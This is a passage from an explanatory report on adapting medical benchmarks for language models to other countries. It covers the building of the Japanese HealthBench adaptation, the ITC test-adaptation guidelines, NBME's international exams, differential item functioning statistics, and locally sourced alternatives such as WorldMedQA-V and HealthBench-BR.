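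A Japanese cardiologist then compares the original, a plain translation and the draft, and either accepts one of the two Japanese texts, rewrites one or drops the question. Two doctors who had no part in the work then answer the Japanese question without seeing the answer key or knowing which words are new. If either doctor chooses an option that differs from the key, the question goes back to the cardiologist.

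The record for this question could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Anticoagulation while a patient with a mechanical valve is off warfarin |
| Original key | Enoxaparin injections at home |
| New key | Unfractionated heparin by drip in hospital |
| Kind of content | Country-dependent answer |
| Sources | Japanese package inserts and heart society guideline, with dates and exact wording |
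| Decisions | Cardiologist accepted the draft; both reviewers chose the key |
| Next check | In a year, or when a source changes |

Some answers need an earlier review date than others. The Japanese criteria in *JHealthBench-L*, for example, include a catch-up policy for HPV vaccination in the 2026 fiscal year, so the evaluator knows in advance when to check them again.

### The International Test Commission's guidelines

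Test makers adapted examinations for other countries long before anyone used examinations to test language models. The International Test Commission, an association for psychological and educational testing, began drafting guidelines for adapting tests in 1994 and published a first edition in 2005, according to *International Test Commission guidelines for test adaptation*. The current *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contain 18 guidelines in six groups. The last column of the table shows how each group applies to medical benchmarks.

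| Group | Guidelines | What an evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | 3 | Get permission from the copyright holder; check that medicine in the two countries overlaps enough for the intended use |
| Test development | 5 | Employ people who know the language, the subject and the country; try the questions out |
| Confirmation | 4 | Show with data that the questions work in the same way in both versions |
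| Administration | 2 | Keep the instructions and conditions equivalent, including the prompt |
| Scoring and interpretation | 2 | Compare scores between versions only as far as the data allow |
| Documentation | 2 | Describe the changes and the evidence, and tell users what the version is for |

The procedure in the heparin example covers most of the development and documentation groups, but not permission or confirmation by data. Permission is a problem with MedQA because its American questions come from commercial study sites and Jin and colleagues relied on fair use, an American rule that many countries don't have. An evaluator who wants to publish an adapted version should get legal advice first.

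The step benchmark makers most often skip is confirming that the adapted questions are equivalent to the originals. cApStAn's *Introducing the Translation and Adaptation Chapter of the ITC/ATP Guidelines* argues that a professional translator, a reviewer and a focus group can't establish this on their own. cApStAn sells translation services for tests, so it has an interest in saying so, but the International Test Commission's guidelines also call for pilot data and statistical evidence.

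### How JHealthBench-L was made

*JHealthBench-L*, from November 2026, is an unusually well-documented medical adaptation. Researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and the health company Ubie adapted HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. Each conversation comes with criteria written by doctors, which add points for good advice and subtract them for errors. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total points divided by the highest possible total.

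OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese. It also marked what might need changing, using 14 tags:

- drugs and devices
- clinical guidelines
- care pathways and referral
- emergency and advice lines
- insurance and billing
- law and regulation
- medical document formats
- public health, screening and vaccination
- disease frequency
- diet, culture and lifestyle
- language
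- dangerous content
- other
- none

GPT-5.5 also estimated how much work each case needed. Its estimate for the criteria matched the first doctor's in only 33 of 79 cases. Two doctors agreed with each other only slightly more often, in 43 of 80. The researchers therefore had doctors review every case in full. This supports having a clinician read every question if the budget allows.

GPT-5.5 then searched the web and drafted a Japanese version of each conversation and criterion, with sources. It labelled each change as a translation, a local replacement or rebuilt logic. Five specialists chose between the translation and the draft, or wrote their own text. Two other doctors reviewed each case without knowing who or what had written each line, and a group that included physicians settled the remaining disputes. The team reviewed 80 cases and dropped one because it asked for a translation from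 English into French. The final version has 79 consultations and 1,022 criteria.

| Decision | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Specialist accepted the model's draft | 831 of 1,030 (80.7%) |
| Specialist kept the plain translation | 149 (14.5%) |
| Specialist rewrote the text | 45 (4.4%) |
| Specialist deleted the criterion | 5 (0.5%) |
| Both reviewers approved without changes | 955 of 1,020 (93.6%) |

The researchers budgeted an hour of doctors' time per case, or 80 hours for 80 cases. Each hour included 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each reviewer. The doctors received about 860,000 yen in total, or about 11,000 yen per case. The actual time may be higher than budgeted.

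The 93.6% approval rate is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the reviewers were reading text that a specialist had already approved. When the same doctors had to judge independently whether an answer met a criterion, they agreed on only 75.6% of 911 items. This is another reason for reviewers to answer a multiple-choice question before they see the answer key.

The reviewers asked for changes to 14.1% of the criteria where the specialist had kept the plain translation, compared with 5.0% of the model's drafts. Questions left unadapted therefore need as much review as adapted ones.

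### Japanese terms that hid foreign premises

Replacing a foreign name with a local one can make a text wrong. The researchers briefed their doctors with a pilot case, left out of the final set, in which an Italian user asks about a cough syrup. One criterion subtracted points for a false statement about the syrup. If they had replaced only the brand name, the criterion would have penalized an accurate statement about the Japanese product, which has different ingredients. They had to change the criterion's logic so that it still penalized the kind of error its author had in mind.

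The blind reviewers found five criteria in the main set that still contained foreign assumptions. In all five, a Japanese term made the text look localized. The paper describes three forms of this mistake: giving a Japanese institution's name to a service that doesn't exist in Japan, leaving the foreign institution in the text beside the Japanese one, and keeping a foreign way of grouping drugs.

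These mistakes are harder to find than untouched American text because the word that would have revealed them may be gone. A text search for foreign names would catch only the second form. Reviewers should check that each local institution in an adapted question does what the question says it does. The rate of five in 1,020 is low, but it includes only the mistakes that the reviewers noticed.

Other faults came from HealthBench itself. One criterion subtracted 8 points for telling a caller to follow the ambulance dispatcher's instructions, which is good advice. In a case about a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant, one criterion added 7 points for suggesting that she might skip or split a dose, and another subtracted 10 for suggesting this without a psychiatrist's advice. Of the 67 items reviewers flagged, roughly a third had faults in the original. The model's draft caused the faults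 in about 18 items, and the translation caused them in about five.

The researchers conclude that models are good at replacing names, while doctors are needed to delete, split and reweight criteria. The claim about models is well supported, since specialists accepted 89.5% of the drafts that made a substantive change. The claim about doctors is partly a result of the study's design, because the instructions prohibited the model from deleting, adding, merging or splitting criteria and from changing points. The model could ask for human review, and did so in five cases. In four of them, a doctor later deleted or revised the criterion.

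### Scores on the translated and localized versions

The researchers tested 18 models on the plain translation and the localized version. The average score rose from 0.424 to 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ranking barely moved. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.817:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Of the 153 pairs that eighteen models form, 139 kept the same order in both versions and 14 reversed, which gives a Kendall rank correlation of (139 − 14)/153, or 0.817. The top two and bottom three models kept their places. Most of the movement was in the middle, where Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, fell from ninth to fourteenth. The best model is the same in either version, but the choice among mid-sized open models might depend on which version is used.

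Individual verdicts changed much more. In 44 cases the conversation was identical in both versions, so the researchers could grade the same answers under both sets of criteria. Regrading answers under unchanged criteria altered 7.3% of verdicts, because a grading model isn't perfectly consistent.

| Change to the criterion | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| New translation only | 10.7% |
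| Edits and specialists' rewrites | 17.8–19.1% |
| Adaptations to Japan | 25.5% |
| Changes made in the final reviews | 28.3% |
| All criteria with changed text | 17.7% |

The difference between 17.7% and 7.3% suggests that changing the text altered about one verdict in ten. Adapting the questions to Japan had more than twice the effect of a new translation.

One example is a consultation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. The translated version awarded 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number, and none of the 54 answers (three from each model) did. The localized version required Japan's number, 119, and 48 of the 54 answers met that criterion. The score of one Claude Opus 5.5 answer for the whole case rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

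The researchers picked this case because it was easy to explain, so it isn't typical. It also doesn't show that expensive specialist review is needed, because anyone in Japan could have corrected the phone number. But it helps explain why a ranking can stay stable when the criteria are wrong. If every model loses the same 9 points, their order doesn't change. The scores are still too low, which matters if a hospital or regulator has set a minimum score.

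The rise of 0.027 also includes the effect of changes made for reasons other than foreign content. Two LLMs classified the reasons for the changes. Across all runs, 335 criteria were consistently classified as changed to fit Japan and 58 as changed for general reasons, such as repairing a fault in the original. The classifications of another 148 differed between runs. In the 44 cases with identical conversations, the average score rose by 0.018, but the 95% interval included zero.

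### What carries over to multiple-choice questions

None of these figures applies directly to MedQA. HealthBench is not derived from the USMLE, some of its foreign premises are Brazilian or Italian, and it consists of open-ended conversations rather than exam questions with a single correct answer. The 79 cases are not even a random sample of HealthBench.

The same procedure can be used for a multiple-choice set. A model can draft the replacements, and doctors can check them in the same order. Corrections to questions that were already wrong also need a separate label from adaptations. If an American answer key was wrong from the start, the evaluator should make the same correction in the English version before comparing scores.

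If the answer key to a multiple-choice question is wrong, the whole point goes to a wrong answer. A bad criterion in HealthBench has a smaller effect, because each case has about 13 criteria and one affects only part of the score.

Such a mistake can also be harder to notice in a multiple-choice test. When the models wrote their own answers, all 54 failed the Brazilian criterion, an obvious sign that something was wrong. Suppose a multiple-choice version for Japan offered "call 192" (the key), "drive to the hospital", "wait an hour" and "take an antacid". Most models would choose the first option because it is the only one that gets help, and would score a point for a number that doesn't reach an ambulance in Japan. A high score on a translated multiple-choice test is therefore no evidence that the American content is gone.

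The Japanese costs give a rough budget. If 9% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions had country-dependent answers, as in the audit's invented sample, the evaluator would need to adapt about 115. At an hour and 11,000 yen each, this would take about 115 hours and cost about 1.3 million yen, on top of the audit. A question with a single key should usually take less than an hour, although its wrong options also need checking.

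### NBME's examinations for other countries

NBME also sells examinations to medical schools abroad. NBME's *International Foundations of Medicine Program Guide for Institutions* (2024) describes two of them, one in basic science and one in clinical science, with content similar to Steps 1 and 2. Committees of medical teachers from around the world develop and review both examinations, and NBME tries out the questions before using them. The clinical examination is available in English, Spanish and Portuguese, but the basic science examination has no Portuguese version.

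The guide doesn't say which American questions the committees removed or how they changed the others. An evaluator can therefore copy the way NBME organizes the work but can't learn from its individual decisions. The questions are also confidential, so they can't serve as a public benchmark.

NBME's aim also differs from localization, because it wants tests that are suitable almost anywhere, and the same Portuguese version has to work in both Portugal and Brazil. The obvious way to do this is to choose questions with the same answer in every country. A committee with that aim would probably drop the question about the 46-year-old and bowel screening, while an evaluator adapting it for England would change the answer key. Leaving out questions whose answers vary by country makes a test fairer to candidates from different countries, but the test then can't show whether a doctor or a model knows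 the local rules.

NBME reports IFOM scores against a comparison group from six regions of the world, and the scores don't count towards an American licence. *International Foundations of Medicine® (IFOM®)*, NBME's page of common questions, explains that the examinations have no general pass mark because institutions use them for different purposes and in different health systems. The makers of a translated benchmark should be just as careful with the American pass mark of 60%.

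According to NBME's *Global Programs*, it also customizes examinations to individual countries' geographic, cultural and medical needs. Its work with Portugal dates to the 2000s, when it developed a 200-question examination with medical schools in Portugal, Italy and Belgium. *Gathering evidence of external validity for the Foundations of Medicine examination* (2009), a study by NBME and the University of Minho, compared Portuguese students' results on parts of the examination with their medical school grades.

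Portugal was also looking for a new way to rank graduates for hospital training. *Participation in the Medical Knowledge Test_Mod. NBME*, a notice from the University of Lisbon's medical faculty (FMUL), reports that the health ministry agreed in September 2008 to a national trial of a new written test. The faculty's name for the test refers to the NBME's model. Stanley's *The Paradigm Shift of Portugal's New Residency Exam* (2021), a blog post for a company that sells study materials, reports that a new four-hour multiple-choice examination followed in 2019.

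French medical schools tried something similar before their national examination of 2004. *Intérêt de transposer un examen américain dans le cadre du futur examen* (2008) describes how 285 students at four schools took 200 multiple-choice questions designed in America and adapted for France. In both countries, test makers gave the adapted questions to local students, a check that medical benchmarks for language models usually lack.

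### Differential item functioning

Students' results can reveal problems that reviewers miss, such as differential item functioning, in which an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. To detect it, the test maker has to compare people with similar scores on the rest of the test, because a lower average in one group may only mean that its members know less.

Suppose 300 American and 300 English students answer the question about the 46-year-old woman, with "stool test now" scored as correct. Both groups read English, so translation can't explain a difference in how they answer.

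| Score on the other questions | American students correct | English students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Middle | 75 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| High | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the three rows into one odds ratio. For each row, it multiplies the number of Americans who were right by the number of English students who were wrong, and divides by the 200 students in the row. It adds up the results and divides them by the same sum for Americans who were wrong and English students who were right:

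(60 × 60/200 + 75 × 45/200 + 90 × 25/200) / (40 × 40/200 + 25 × 55/200 + 10 × 75/200) = 46.1/18.6 = 2.5

An American student's odds of choosing the answer marked correct are 2.5 times those of an equally able student in the other country. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The American testing organization ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35 and generally counts a result beyond 1.5 in either direction as large. The result here is −2.1, so a clinician should review the question.

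The statistic measures the difference but doesn't identify its cause. In this case the key follows the American starting age, but a bad translation or a topic that one country teaches earlier could produce the same number. The method can also miss a problem if many questions favour Americans, because the score on the other questions then favours them too, and English students are matched with less able Americans. Test makers reduce this error by removing the flagged questions from the matching score and calculating again. A question can also favour one group among weak students and the other among strong ones, so that the rows partly cancel out. Looking at each row separately would show this.

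Language models are poor substitutes for the students in this calculation. A benchmark typically tests only one or two dozen models, which is too few, and many of them learned from the same text, so they aren't independent enough. A pilot with a few hundred medical students in the target country is better. It could include only the adapted questions and about 50 unchanged ones for matching. American students would have to answer the original versions.

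If that is too expensive, the evaluator can list the questions on which most of the strongest models choose the same option, and it differs from the answer key, then ask a clinician to reread them. This costs almost nothing and finds some wrong keys. It will miss questions where the models' answers depend on the same American assumption as the key, so it should supplement clinical review, not replace it.

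### Adapting, borrowing or writing new questions

Adaptation can correct MedQA's answer keys, but the benchmark would still be old and saturated, and its public questions would still be in training data. Adaptation also can't add topics that American examiners left out.

Using questions from a country's own examination avoids the American premises. *WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 568 questions with images from national examinations in Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain. Clinicians from each country checked the extracted questions and their English translations.

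Questions aren't always easier for a model in English. GPT-4o scored 75% on the Brazilian questions in Portuguese and 67% in English, but on the Israeli questions it scored 58% in Hebrew and 63% in English. One possible reason for the Brazilian result is that the model uses Portuguese as a clue that the question is about Brazilian medicine, and loses that clue in English, but Matos and colleagues didn't test this. With an average of 142 questions per country, the differences could also be partly chance.

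Local examinations have their own problems. The four in *WorldMedQA-V* serve different purposes, so a model's scores can't be compared between countries as if the tests were equally hard. Brazil's, for example, is for doctors who trained abroad, while Spain's is for entry to specialist training. Published exams may also be in the models' training data, and their answer keys go out of date too. Removing the images from the questions changed the GPT models' accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, so the images seem to matter little for some models.

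An evaluator can start from national guidelines if there is no suitable examination. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, did this for Brazil's public health system with HealthBench-BR, which is not an adaptation of HealthBench. They had GPT-5.2 write pairs of statements from each of 178 official guidelines, 1,780 statements in all. One statement in each pair was faithful to the guideline, and the other changed a detail, such as a dose or the interval between tests.

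The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly judged 79.3% of the statements in the test half, far below the scores on MedQA, even though random guessing would get 50% here. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't have the answer, it had the answer for about 59% of the statements ((79.3 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.586). It labeled 63.3% of the statements true, so its errors weren't all random guesses.

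Each HealthBench-BR answer key comes from a dated national document, so it is easy to check and update. But the test mainly measures whether a model remembers the guidelines. A small model without special training scored 59.4% without search and 90.0% when it could search them. Abonizio and colleagues acknowledge that the test involves no real clinical encounters, and they don't report having clinicians check the statements. The statements also name their topic, so answering them doesn't require recognizing which guideline applies to a patient, as a USMLE-style vignette does.

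Guidelines can supply many more questions. Tan and colleagues drew on 3,418 guideline documents in English, German and Chinese from the past ten years. Including ten years of guidelines widens coverage, but a recommendation from 2017 may no longer be current, which could make the answer key wrong. Evaluators who use such a collection have to check whether newer guidelines have replaced any of the documents.

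Published patient cases are closer to clinical work. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) describes ClinicalBr, a set of 2,892 cases built from reports in Brazilian medical journals. Models have to suggest diagnoses, tests and treatments, and every case appears in both Portuguese and English. But doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so such a set probably contains too many rare diseases to represent a Brazilian clinic.

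The choice depends on the claim the score has to support. Adaptation is worthwhile when the evaluator needs matched questions for two countries and the audit finds few country-dependent answers. Plain translation, as in the Swedish set by Molavi and colleagues, is enough if the evaluator only wants to measure how much accuracy a model loses in another language. To claim that a model's medical knowledge matches practice in the target country, an evaluator should start with that country's own examination, if its terms allow this, and write extra questions from current guidelines on topics the examination covers thinly. Local clinicians should answer the extra questions blind too, because a model that writes questions from a Brazilian guideline can still produce a wrong answer key.
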